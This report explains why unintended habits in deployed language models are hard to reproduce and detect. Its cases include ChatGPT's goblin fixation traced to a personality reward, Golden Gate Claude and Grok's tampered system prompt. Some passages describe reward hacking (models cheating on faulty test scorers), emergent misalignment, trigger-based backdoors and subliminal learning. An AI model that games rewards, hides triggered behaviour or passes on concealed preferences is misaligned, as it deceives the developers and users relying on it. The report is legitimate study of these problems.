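# Anomalous behaviour in deployed language models: why it is hard to reproduce and how to detect it before release

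## What counts as anomalous behaviour in a deployed language model

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors more and more often in late 2025. Mother Jones (2026) collected examples from users, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

OpenAI unintentionally produced a chatbot that talks about goblins. Faults like this are hard to study because the model answers most questions normally and any single answer is weak evidence. Describing the fault exactly requires some background on how a language model produces text and on everything between the model and the user.

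### How a language model produces text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a computational system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, its inputs and outputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A capital letter or a leading space can change the tokens, so two prompts that look the same to a reader may be different inputs to the model.

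The model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. In the textbook's example, which uses a toy vocabulary of four words, the phrase "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. Software then draws one token at random in those proportions, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This random draw is called sampling. Each draw changes the probabilities for everything after it, so the same question can produce quite different answers.

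A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. The network's raw output is a score $u_i$ for each token $i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. In a worked example from an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin show "all" rising from 0.44 at a temperature of 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. The word "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02 and then to practically nothing. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and the same context with the same probabilities gives the same text every time. Chatbots mostly don't run that way, because the text comes out generic and repetitive. Plain random sampling has the opposite trouble. The vocabulary contains a great many unlikely tokens, and although each one is rare, together they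 come up often enough to produce weird sentences. A strange answer may therefore be an unlucky draw from a model with nothing wrong with it.

### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers in its neural network that training sets. Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example responses to instructions, which developers sometimes generate with earlier models. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, to make the chosen kind more probable. The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems with a clear right answer, such as mathematics.

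Reinforcement learning is also used more widely, including to train tone and manner. The model generates responses, a reward signal scores each one, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The scores may be based on human judgements. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes a version in which people rank two or more texts and training favours outputs like the higher-ranked ones. The procedure does not isolate which feature of a response earned its score, so incidental wording can become more common along with the quality the developer wanted.

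### The product is more than the weights

A deployed model's weights stay fixed while people chat with it, but the text it receives changes, and users see only part of that text. The developer or operator writes a hidden system prompt that comes before the user's message; Jurafsky and Martin put the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1,700 words. The model also receives the conversation so far, and many products add stored memories of earlier conversations, so two people who type the same question may be submitting very different inputs. The model runs on a serving system, the hardware and software that route each request, choose the tokens, and often process several requests together as a batch, which the University of Virginia explains as a way to improve efficiency.

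How often a model misbehaves can depend heavily on the conditions of use, so a description of its behaviour is incomplete without them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on real past conversations, in an environment meant to resemble the live product. In the test, the rate of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, was 1.7 per 100,000 responses. In live use, the same model's rate was 35.2, about twenty-one times higher. The team attributes most of the gap to differences between the test and live environments, and a smaller part to changes in what users asked. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within the life of one deployed model than between that model and its successor, although changes to the system prompt during the same period make that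 comparison less clear.

### Rates, prompts and standards

Anomalous behaviour is output that departs from what the developer intended, or from a reference model, at a measurable rate on some class of prompts. A rate is needed because sampling makes almost any single output possible, and the class of prompts must be specified because a behaviour can be common in one kind of conversation and absent from the rest. Without an intention or a reference model to compare against, calling an output anomalous would only mean that somebody found it surprising.

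Two different quantities go by the name of rate, and confusing them causes a lot of trouble. One belongs to a single prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability: the probability that one fixed prompt produces the behaviour when the software samples a fresh response. If $B(o)$ equals 1 when output $o$ shows the behaviour and 0 when it does not, then for a prompt $x$

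$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D(x)}\,[B(o)]$$

where $D(x)$ is the distribution of outputs that the model gives for that prompt. In practice one samples many responses and counts. Any one response either shows the behaviour or doesn't, but the probability behind it can take any value from 0 to 1, and Jones and colleagues found many prompts where it was below 0.01 without being zero.

Prevalence, by contrast, belongs to the whole deployment. It is the share of all responses in use that show the behaviour, which makes it an average of elicitation probabilities weighted by how often each prompt occurs. Suppose a chatbot answers a million prompts a day, and consider two unwanted behaviours (the numbers are invented):

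| Behaviour | Prompts | Number a day | Elicitation probability | Expected cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | questions about cleaning an oven in a playful style | 20 | 0.95 | 19 |
| A | all other prompts | 999,980 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| B | every prompt | 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 20 |

Behaviours A and B both have a prevalence of 20 in a million, or 0.002%. Behaviour A appears almost every time someone asks a playful oven question, but no prompt reliably produces behaviour B. A developer who tracks only the overall rate cannot distinguish the two. Jones and colleagues note that deployed models process billions of queries a day. At one billion, even a prevalence of 0.002% means 20,000 cases daily.

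The gap between the two quantities also explains how users and developers can disagree in good faith. Gizmodo reported that some users saw "goblin" in "almost every conversation", although OpenAI had checked the overall prevalence a few months earlier and had not found it especially alarming. If the behaviour was concentrated in some users' settings, they could both be right. The measured rate also depends on whether one counts responses or conversations. If a word appears in one response in ten, and responses are independent, it will appear in more than half of seven-response conversations.

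A trigger is a condition that makes an anomaly much more likely. It may be a form of words, a setting, a stored memory or even the hardware that handled the request, and the user may not know it is present. The main trigger for ChatGPT's goblin mentions was a "Nerdy" personality setting, which according to OpenAI accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. Responses with the setting therefore had roughly 78 times as many mentions on average as those without it. But a third of the mentions occurred without the setting, so an anomaly can occur without its trigger.

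### What a fixation is, and what it is not

A fixation is an anomaly in which a model returns to one subject, word or theme that the prompt does not call for. A program that only counts the word "goblin" will also count appropriate uses, such as in a plan for a fantasy game. When OpenAI searched its training data for other overused creatures, it found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

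Factual errors are different from fixations. Anthropic's glossary treats hallucination as a failure to give accurate information, and a reader can check for that in a single answer. A fixation may involve no false statements. A model that once gives the wrong boiling point for ethanol has made an error, while one that keeps bringing ethanol into answers about income tax has a fixation, even if every fact about ethanol is right.

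A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a response that the developer trained the model to refuse. Jones and colleagues use the example of instructions for making chlorine gas. A successful jailbreak produces output that the developer didn't intend. Such output may also be rare, since Jones and colleagues found that jailbreaks that seem to fail can succeed if the model is sampled enough times. But the output shows no fixation, because the prompt asked about chlorine gas.

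A planted backdoor is harder to distinguish from an accidental fixation by looking only at the model's behaviour. Somebody with access to the training process deliberately teaches the model to behave differently when a secret phrase or other signal appears. The figures could look just like those for behaviour A in the table, near-certain on a few prompts and almost absent elsewhere. The two differ in how the behaviour arose, and this affects testing. Nobody is hiding an accidental fixation, but whoever plants a backdoor can choose a signal that ordinary users will never type, and a tester working through ordinary conversations would then have little hope of finding it.

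A style that the user has chosen is not anomalous. ChatGPT lets users choose among preset combinations of style and tone, as Android Authority explains, and a user who picks a playful one should expect jokes. The system prompt for the Nerdy setting included an instruction for "playful use of language", but no instruction to mention the same few creatures each time. Users who picked that setting had expressed a preference for playfulness, but not for the fixation on goblins that came with it.

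### Two hard cases

Under the definition above, the use of a word can be anomalous because of how often it appears, even if the word is harmless in any single answer. After the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% compared with earlier use. OpenAI says that one "little goblin" might be charming, and no reviewer who read only one such response could call it a fault.

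Comparison with a reference model is not enough to identify anomalous behaviour. A rise of 175% from a tiny base is still tiny, and a new model will use thousands of words more or less often than the last one did, mostly for reasons nobody minds. If the older model already had the habit, the comparison will understate it or miss it. OpenAI says its models' habit of mentioning creatures may have begun before GPT-5.1. A comparison can therefore turn up candidates, but somebody still has to decide whether each change is unwanted. Developers rarely think to write such decisions down in advance. OpenAI added an instruction against talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons only after the goblins had appeared. The intention in such cases becomes explicit after the fault, which is awkward for a definition based on intention but seems unavoidable.

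The other hard case is a recurring theme that comes from the user's own history. Tom's Guide's *AI isn’t gaining consciousness* describes "spiralism", a movement among chatbot users who reported strikingly similar conversations about spirals, hidden knowledge and conscious machines. The article attributes this to models continuing the conversation they are given and to current products carrying over material from earlier ones. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes how delusions can grow when a chatbot encourages grandiose or imaginary ideas. If a person has talked about past lives for weeks and the chatbot keeps to the subject, the context explains the behaviour and it is not a fixation. The behaviour may well be anomalous in a different way if the developer intended the model to question such beliefs and it affirms them.

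It would be different if the same person asked for help with a tax form and past lives came up again. One could look for the cause by asking the tax question many times with the stored memory and many times without it. If the theme disappears along with the memory, the user's history was the trigger, and the product is repeatedly bringing up something the user once said. If the theme stays, and also turns up for people who never raised it, the weights or the system prompt are more likely causes. The similarity of the spiral reports is only weak evidence that the theme comes from the models, because people in an online movement read one another's posts and may prompt accordingly, and those whose conversations never reached a spiral have no reason to report that.

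### Where a cause can lie

Anomalous behaviour can have four kinds of cause. Training may have left a tendency towards it in the weights. The system prompt, the conversation or a stored memory may produce it even in a model whose training was sound. Training may have poorly prepared the model for an unusual input. The serving system may corrupt the computation or pick the wrong tokens, so that the user sees text the model would be unlikely to produce if it were served correctly. These causes can combine, as when a system prompt brings out a tendency left by training, and the output seldom shows which of them were responsible.

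## How training can teach a model to fixate

ChatGPT's goblin habit is a useful case for studying how training leaves a fixation in a model's weights, because OpenAI tracked the habit through several models and published figures on it. Those figures support some parts of OpenAI's explanation much better than others.

### The habit and the Nerdy personality

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked for both to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither word was common enough to look alarming, and OpenAI did not pursue the matter for some months.

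With GPT-5.4, users started complaining about the word itself. On the forum Hacker News, the user pants2, in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, reported three goblins in four messages of one chat, including "hiding exclusions like little goblins". OpenAI ran a second analysis and this time found the mentions concentrated among users of the Nerdy personality. If ChatGPT gives $N$ responses containing $G$ mentions in total, the 78-fold difference in rate follows from Nerdy's share of each:

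$$\frac{0.667\,G \,/\, 0.025\,N}{0.333\,G \,/\, 0.975\,N} = \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

OpenAI reasoned that goblin mentions would have been spread more evenly if the model had merely picked up an internet trend. That seems right, but the ratio alone doesn't show that training was the cause. The Nerdy system prompt includes an instruction to use playful language, which OpenAI concedes is part of the explanation, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask it different questions.

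The change over time is more informative. A chart from OpenAI compares goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 with those in GPT-5.2, personality by personality:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | GPT-5.4 as a multiple of GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | fell | below 1 |

If the 78-fold ratio describes GPT-5.4 and most responses outside Nerdy used the Default personality, then under GPT-5.2 the Nerdy rate would have been only about three times the rate elsewhere (78 × 1.64 / 39.8). This estimate is rough, but if the prompt and the users stayed much the same between the two models, something in the weights must have changed.

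### The reward audit

OpenAI suspected that the cause was the part of its training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. To check, its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to examine responses that models had generated during reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared how the various reward signals had scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and responses containing neither. The signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

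Comparing responses to the same task is a sensible design because it rules out the possibility that goblins simply appear in tasks where scores are high anyway. The published result is limited, however, because it includes the number of datasets with a positive difference in score but not the size of the difference. In almost a quarter of the datasets, the difference was not positive.

A modest tilt could still have a large effect. In a common form of reinforcement learning, training maximises the reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $r(x,y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best attainable model has

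$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If a creature word adds a fixed amount $\delta$ to the score of an otherwise equal response, training multiplies the odds of a creature word by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. A bonus equal to $\beta$ multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a fortyfold increase, about what happened under Nerdy, requires a bonus of only 3.7 times $\beta$. OpenAI hasn't published its training objective, so this calculation illustrates the mechanism and doesn't reconstruct its run.

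The formula also implies that a reward cannot make a model mention goblins if the starting model never does, because $\pi_0$ is then zero for every response that contains one, and any multiple of zero is zero. The model must already have been using creature metaphors now and then before the reward could make them more common.

### Beyond the Nerdy personality

The audit accounted for goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but a third of all mentions came from responses without it. OpenAI therefore tracked the rate of creature words during training, both with and without the prompt. The two rates rose together by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the prompt started much lower. OpenAI had applied the reward only in the Nerdy condition, so it concluded that the habit had transferred to responses without the prompt.

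Transfer of this kind is unsurprising in principle, because one set of weights serves every personality, and an adjustment made under one prompt can alter the output under another. OpenAI also describes a slower route, through training data, in five steps:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic appears more often in the responses that the model generates during training.
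4. Developers reuse some of those responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model trained on them produces the tic still more readily.

Once text that mentions goblins is in the fine-tuning data, later models can learn the habit by imitation, without being rewarded for it further. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins when it searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

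In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. Based on the shares above, they would fall by about two-thirds if Nerdy users moved to other settings and then saw goblins as often as everyone else. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone knew the cause. GPT-5.5 was released without a Nerdy setting, but it still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had without the setting. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex. OpenAI released it with the instruction not to talk about creatures, which people found in the Codex system prompt within days, as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) recounts.

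### How good is the explanation?

The evidence that training amplified the model's habit of using creature words is fairly strong. OpenAI identified a reward that measurably favoured these words, and the habit grew most in the personality where that reward applied. The company doesn't explain why the reward favoured them, or why the model was using goblin metaphors before the reward made them common.

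A plausible guess is that the model learned the word from engineers' writing. A commenter in the Hacker News thread pointed out that engineers already talk about "gremlins in the machine", and that such metaphors convey hidden, unpredictable trouble in one word. A model trained on their writing would sometimes use "gremlin", and a scorer that rewards nerdy playfulness might well rate it highly. The origins of other overused words are just as uncertain. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) review the research on vocabulary such as "delve" and "intricate", including a study by Juzek and Ward that identified 21 words overrepresented in scientific abstracts. Comparisons between models suggested that preference training plausibly contributes, but an exploratory study with human readers did not establish the mechanism.

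The audit also has a confounder. Responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have been scoring the playfulness. This would be easy to test by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in a few thousand responses, changing nothing else, and scoring them again. If the scores fell, the reward favoured the word itself. If they hardly changed, the reward favoured the playful style, and another tic could replace goblins after they were removed from the training data.

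The evidence for transfer is weaker than the evidence for amplification because it is correlational. Mentions rose with and without the Nerdy prompt during the same training, but other rewards and perhaps other data were also acting on the model, so a common cause could have raised both rates. OpenAI's published figures also show different patterns in training and in the live product. During training the relative increases were nearly equal, yet between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 mentions in the live product grew about fortyfold under Nerdy and only 1.6-fold under Default. The two comparisons cover different periods and different prompts, so they needn't match, but OpenAI does not reconcile them. The intermediate figures for Quirky and Friendly could mean that the habit transferred most readily to similar styles, or equally that the rewards for those personalities also favoured such mentions, but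 less strongly.

A controlled training experiment would settle most of this. OpenAI could take one checkpoint from before the personality training and continue training it in four ways, with and without the Nerdy reward, and with and without reusing the resulting responses as fine-tuning data. Everything else would stay the same, and each version would need several runs with different random seeds. OpenAI would then count mentions of goblins in responses to ordinary prompts with no personality set. If the reward alone raised the count, the habit transferred directly through the weights. If the count rose only when the responses were reused as training data, that feedback loop was responsible. The effects of OpenAI's actual repair can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together.

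### A goblin experiment on small models

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran something close to part of that experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, using supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They took 10,000 user prompts from a public dataset and had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer them under an instruction to be nerdy and always include the word "goblin". They kept the answers that complied and set aside 1,000 prompts for testing. They then fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on these answers. The copies of each model differed only in the system prompt that preceded every training example. The researchers counted mentions of goblins under the training prompt and various other prompts.

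How far the habit of mentioning goblins spread to other prompts depended heavily on the training prompt. When Qwen3-4B was trained with "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 60.1% and 50.5%. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was largely limited to that prompt, with a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than under others. This counts against the simplest version of OpenAI's account, in which training a habit under a nerdy persona is enough to spread it everywhere.

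The order of training mattered a great deal. In another experiment, the team first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained the same habit under a persona. The figures below are averages over three persona prompts.

| Training | Goblin rate under the persona prompt | Goblin rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
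| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Much of the 68.0% was already there after the first stage, but persona training raised the rate under other prompts by 21.6 points in a model that already had the habit and left it near zero in one that didn't. If something similar holds for large models, OpenAI's feedback loop looks more important than its direct transfer. Fine-tuning on answers full of goblins without the Nerdy prompt would give the model the habit in its ordinary responses, and any later reward under the Nerdy prompt could then strengthen it across prompts. The early rise in GPT-5.1 also fits this explanation, if the habit was already present in ordinary responses by then.

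Zhao and colleagues suggest an explanation for the pattern: a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it presents when given no other instructions, and this default influences its behaviour under every other persona. Training that alters the default would therefore have widespread effects. To measure how far a prompt is from the default, they fed the model 10,000 web texts under that prompt, averaged the internal activations at the last input token, and calculated the cosine distance from the same average with no system prompt. They compared this distance, measured before fine-tuning, with how narrowly each habit stayed within its training prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models covering 15 prompts and four habits, prompts further from the default gave narrower habits, with a mean correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. They regard the distance as a way to rank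 prompts and do not claim that it predicts how far a given habit will spread.

They also tried to locate the habit in the model's computation. They ran a fine-tuned model on a prompt while replacing its internal activations, one layer at a time, with those of the original model. In models with a narrow goblin habit, replacing the activations at the system prompt removed much of the habit. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, this had little effect, and the habit depended on the few tokens that introduce the assistant's turn. Those tokens are the same in every conversation, which would explain why the habit persisted across prompts.

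These results come from small models, and every training example contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's reward only tilted the scores towards goblins. Reinforcement learning might spread a habit differently. Another test in the paper used reinforcement learning on a different behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty scoring program that the model could satisfy without solving the problem. The model cheated in 49.8% of responses under the programmer prompt used in training, and in 53.6% under a prompt telling it not to cheat. A behaviour taught by a reward can therefore spread to other prompts, at least when the training prompt is as ordinary as "You are an expert Python programmer".

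The team found a different remedy for the goblins from OpenAI's. They trained the model on the goblin examples together with answers the original model had given with no system prompt. In the helpful-assistant case with Qwen3-4B, this cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.0%, while the rate under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 62.7%. A developer could use this method to keep one personality playful without changing the others, and wouldn't have to know in advance which words to filter.

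### Other habits that spread

Training a model on a narrow task can cause harmful behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The spread therefore depended on the context in which the model learned to write the code.

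*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), a later paper from an overlapping team, gives an example closer to a fixation. The researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to behave as though it were living in the nineteenth century, citing the telegraph when asked about recent inventions.

Whether a habit appears only with its trigger seems to depend on the training data. Betley and colleagues trained one model to write insecure code when a marker word was present and secure code otherwise. Without the marker, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each preceded by a trigger. On general questions, between 57% and 67% of its answers were misaligned with the trigger, depending on which of four triggers they had used, and between 28% and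 49% were misaligned without it. The two studies used different models and subject matter. A more basic difference is that Betley and colleagues included examples of good behaviour without the trigger, while the financial conversations gave the model no reason to behave differently when the trigger was missing. When Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour in the absence of a system prompt, misaligned answers without the trigger fell to between 2% and 5%. A reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt would likewise do nothing to discourage mentions of goblins under other prompts.

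Training a model to have a particular personality can also make it less accurate. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. On tasks where mistakes matter, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than before. They also agreed with false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not drop, so a developer looking only at those would have missed the change.

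In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, however, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit faulty rewards, and did so often, without becoming more broadly misaligned. What they learned carried over mainly to tasks similar to the training tasks, and the researchers say that parts of this pattern still confuse them.

There is also no agreed theory of why habits spread when they do. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) turns several rival explanations into written hypotheses for predicting which traits will affect which others. One is that fine-tuning teaches surface features such as warmth, hedging or length, which happen to affect results on other tests. Another is that it shifts the assistant's persona along a few directions already learned in pretraining. The first would predict more mentions of goblins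 wherever the style is lively, even if the model's character is otherwise unchanged. The second would predict that other marks of the Nerdy persona, such as enthusiasm for the scientific method, had also spread into ordinary answers. OpenAI's published counts cover only the creature words, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Training data that never mention the subject

OpenAI's repair included filtering out training examples with creature words. This keeps one model from passing its goblins to the next through text that mentions them, but a model may also pass on a preference through data that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt saying that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not purely numerical and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same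 model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned copy said "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or very similar weights. A student built from a different base model generally did not acquire the preference. The researchers also give a mathematical reason to expect this. If both models start from the same weights, a small enough training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's output, on any subject, will not move the student away from the teacher and will generally bring it closer.

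Developers train new models on the output of earlier ones, so a tendency might survive a filter that removes every mention of goblins. The absence of creature words from the training data is therefore weak evidence that the tendency is gone, and counting them in the next model's answers is a better check. It is hard to judge how much this matters for ChatGPT. Cloud and colleagues trained the student entirely on output from a teacher with a strong preference, while goblins were a rare quirk in a large and varied dataset, and OpenAI has not said which models in its series share starting weights.

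### Producing a fixation without training

A much older demonstration shows that a small change inside a model can produce a fixation. In May 2024, Anthropic released *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of its Claude 3 Sonnet model, for 24 hours. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge.

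Anthropic had neither retrained the model nor instructed it to talk about bridges. Its researchers had earlier trained a second, smaller network to break down Claude's internal activations into millions of components called features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable subject. An activation vector $x$ inside the model is then approximately

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction belonging to feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, which for most features is zero at any given moment. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. To amplify it, the researchers held its strength at a chosen high value $c$ whatever the input was, which amounts to replacing $x$ with

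$$x' = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i$$

and letting the rest of the network run as usual. In their experiments, setting $c$ to ten times the feature's normal maximum was enough for Claude to describe itself as the bridge.

Amplifying one feature is therefore enough to produce a fixation, and the model can remain fluent, but ordinary fixations may arise differently. The bridge feature was active regardless of the prompt, while ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were concentrated in one personality, and OpenAI has not published an analysis of the features involved. A reward could make a word more frequent by strengthening a goblin feature, or by changing the way many features combine when the model produces a metaphor. Examining the models' internals before and after the personality training would help to distinguish these explanations.

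### A tic with no published cause

Claude also tells users to go to sleep, and nobody has publicly explained why. In May 2026, *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described hundreds of Reddit users whom Claude had told to get some rest, sometimes several times in a conversation. One user said that it often happened at about 8:30 in the morning. Anthropic did not immediately answer questions about the cause, but Sam McAllister, an employee, wrote on X that it was a "bit of a character tic" and that the company hoped to fix it in future models. This is weak evidence that the cause lies in the weights, since Anthropic could change a faulty system prompt without waiting for a new model.

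Outside experts suggested other explanations to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, thought Claude might be repeating phrases that people use in similar situations in its training data. Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI laboratory, suggested that a hidden system prompt might be responsible, or that Claude might say goodbye as a conversation nears the limit of the text it can take in. These guesses lead to different predictions. If conversation length is the trigger, the advice should become more common as a chat fills up, at any time of day. If the system prompt is responsible, the advice should disappear when a developer runs the same conversation without that prompt. If Claude is imitating its training data, mentions of tiredness or late nights should trigger the advice even in short chats with no system prompt.

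## How instructions, stored context and unusual inputs bring out a fixation

Some people guess that Claude's bedtime advice comes from a hidden system prompt or an overly long conversation, rather than from the model's weights. Nobody has confirmed these guesses, but the text a model receives can bring on a fixation within minutes without any change to the weights. The best-known case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

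### Grok's altered system prompt

Users of the social network X can get a reply from the chatbot Grok by tagging @grok in a post. On 14 May 2025, the account began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the country's white population, in replies to unrelated posts. It replied to dozens of posts this way, according to Wiggers (2025) in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. The fault lasted several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

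xAI gave its explanation the next day. In a statement that Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reproduces in part, the company said that somebody had modified the bot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in the words of the statement quoted by IT-Online. Whoever made it had got round the company's review of prompt changes, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* relates. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stop employees from editing them without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. It had blamed an unauthorised change once before, in February 2025, after Grok briefly censored some sources.

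Outsiders could check only part of this. The replies were public, so outsiders could confirm their subject and roughly when they began and ended. They came from the one account whose prompt xAI says somebody changed, and they stopped within hours, much faster than a company can retrain a large model. Both facts fit a change of prompt. But xAI did not disclose what the change was or who made it, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. The prompts on GitHub don't show either, because xAI posted them after the incident, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes.

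*xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee* quotes Grok's own explanation, which described an instruction to treat the genocide story as true and to work that view into its replies "even if the query is unrelated". Such an instruction would explain the fixation, but a language model asked why it keeps mentioning a subject can produce a plausible instruction whether or not one exists. The explanation would be stronger evidence if many users, asking in different words in separate threads, had received the same sentences, because invented text usually varies between samples, while a model with real instructions in its input can copy them.

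xAI has not explained why the fault appeared only "in certain contexts", as Wiggers puts it. Sampling would account for some of the normal replies, and the subject of the post probably accounts for more. Suppose an instruction $c$ multiplies the odds of a theme $T$ by a constant $K$, whatever post $x$ the model is answering:

$$\frac{p(T \mid c, x)}{1 - p(T \mid c, x)} = K\,\frac{p(T \mid x)}{1 - p(T \mid x)}$$

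If $K$ is a million, a post about politics that had a one in a million chance of drawing the theme in a reply now has a one in two chance. A post about baseball, which started at one in a hundred million, now has a chance of about one in a hundred. These numbers are invented, and a real instruction won't have the same effect on every question, but they show how one altered prompt could make the fixation obvious to some users while others notice nothing.

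Grok's next major incident involved a different kind of instruction. On 8 July 2025 the @grok account praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code that fed the bot its instructions. It said the update was live for about 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model. The update had brought back old instructions, including one to tell it like it is without fear of offending politically correct people, and another to reflect the tone and context of the post being answered. xAI said it had identified the harmful lines by experimenting with the instructions.

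If both explanations are right, the May prompt named the subject of the fixation, so a reviewer could have caught the change by reading it. The July instructions didn't name the subject and look like ordinary advice on tone. The extremism came from the posts Grok was imitating, so a reviewer would have had to run the prompt on hostile posts to see the problem.

### What the model carries over from earlier text

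A stored memory affects the model in much the same way as a system prompt. The network processes notes on a user's past conversations like any other text in its input, and a subject that takes up much of the input is more likely to appear in the output, whether or not the question calls for it.

Earlier turns of the same conversation have this effect too, and the model wrote about half of them. A theme that turns up once by chance becomes part of the input for every later turn. In an invented example, a theme has a 2% chance of appearing in each turn until it first comes up, and a 60% chance in each turn after that. By the thirtieth turn, there is a 44% chance that it has already come up, so it appears in that turn about 28% of the time. A developer who tests the model only on opening questions would see the theme in 2% of responses.

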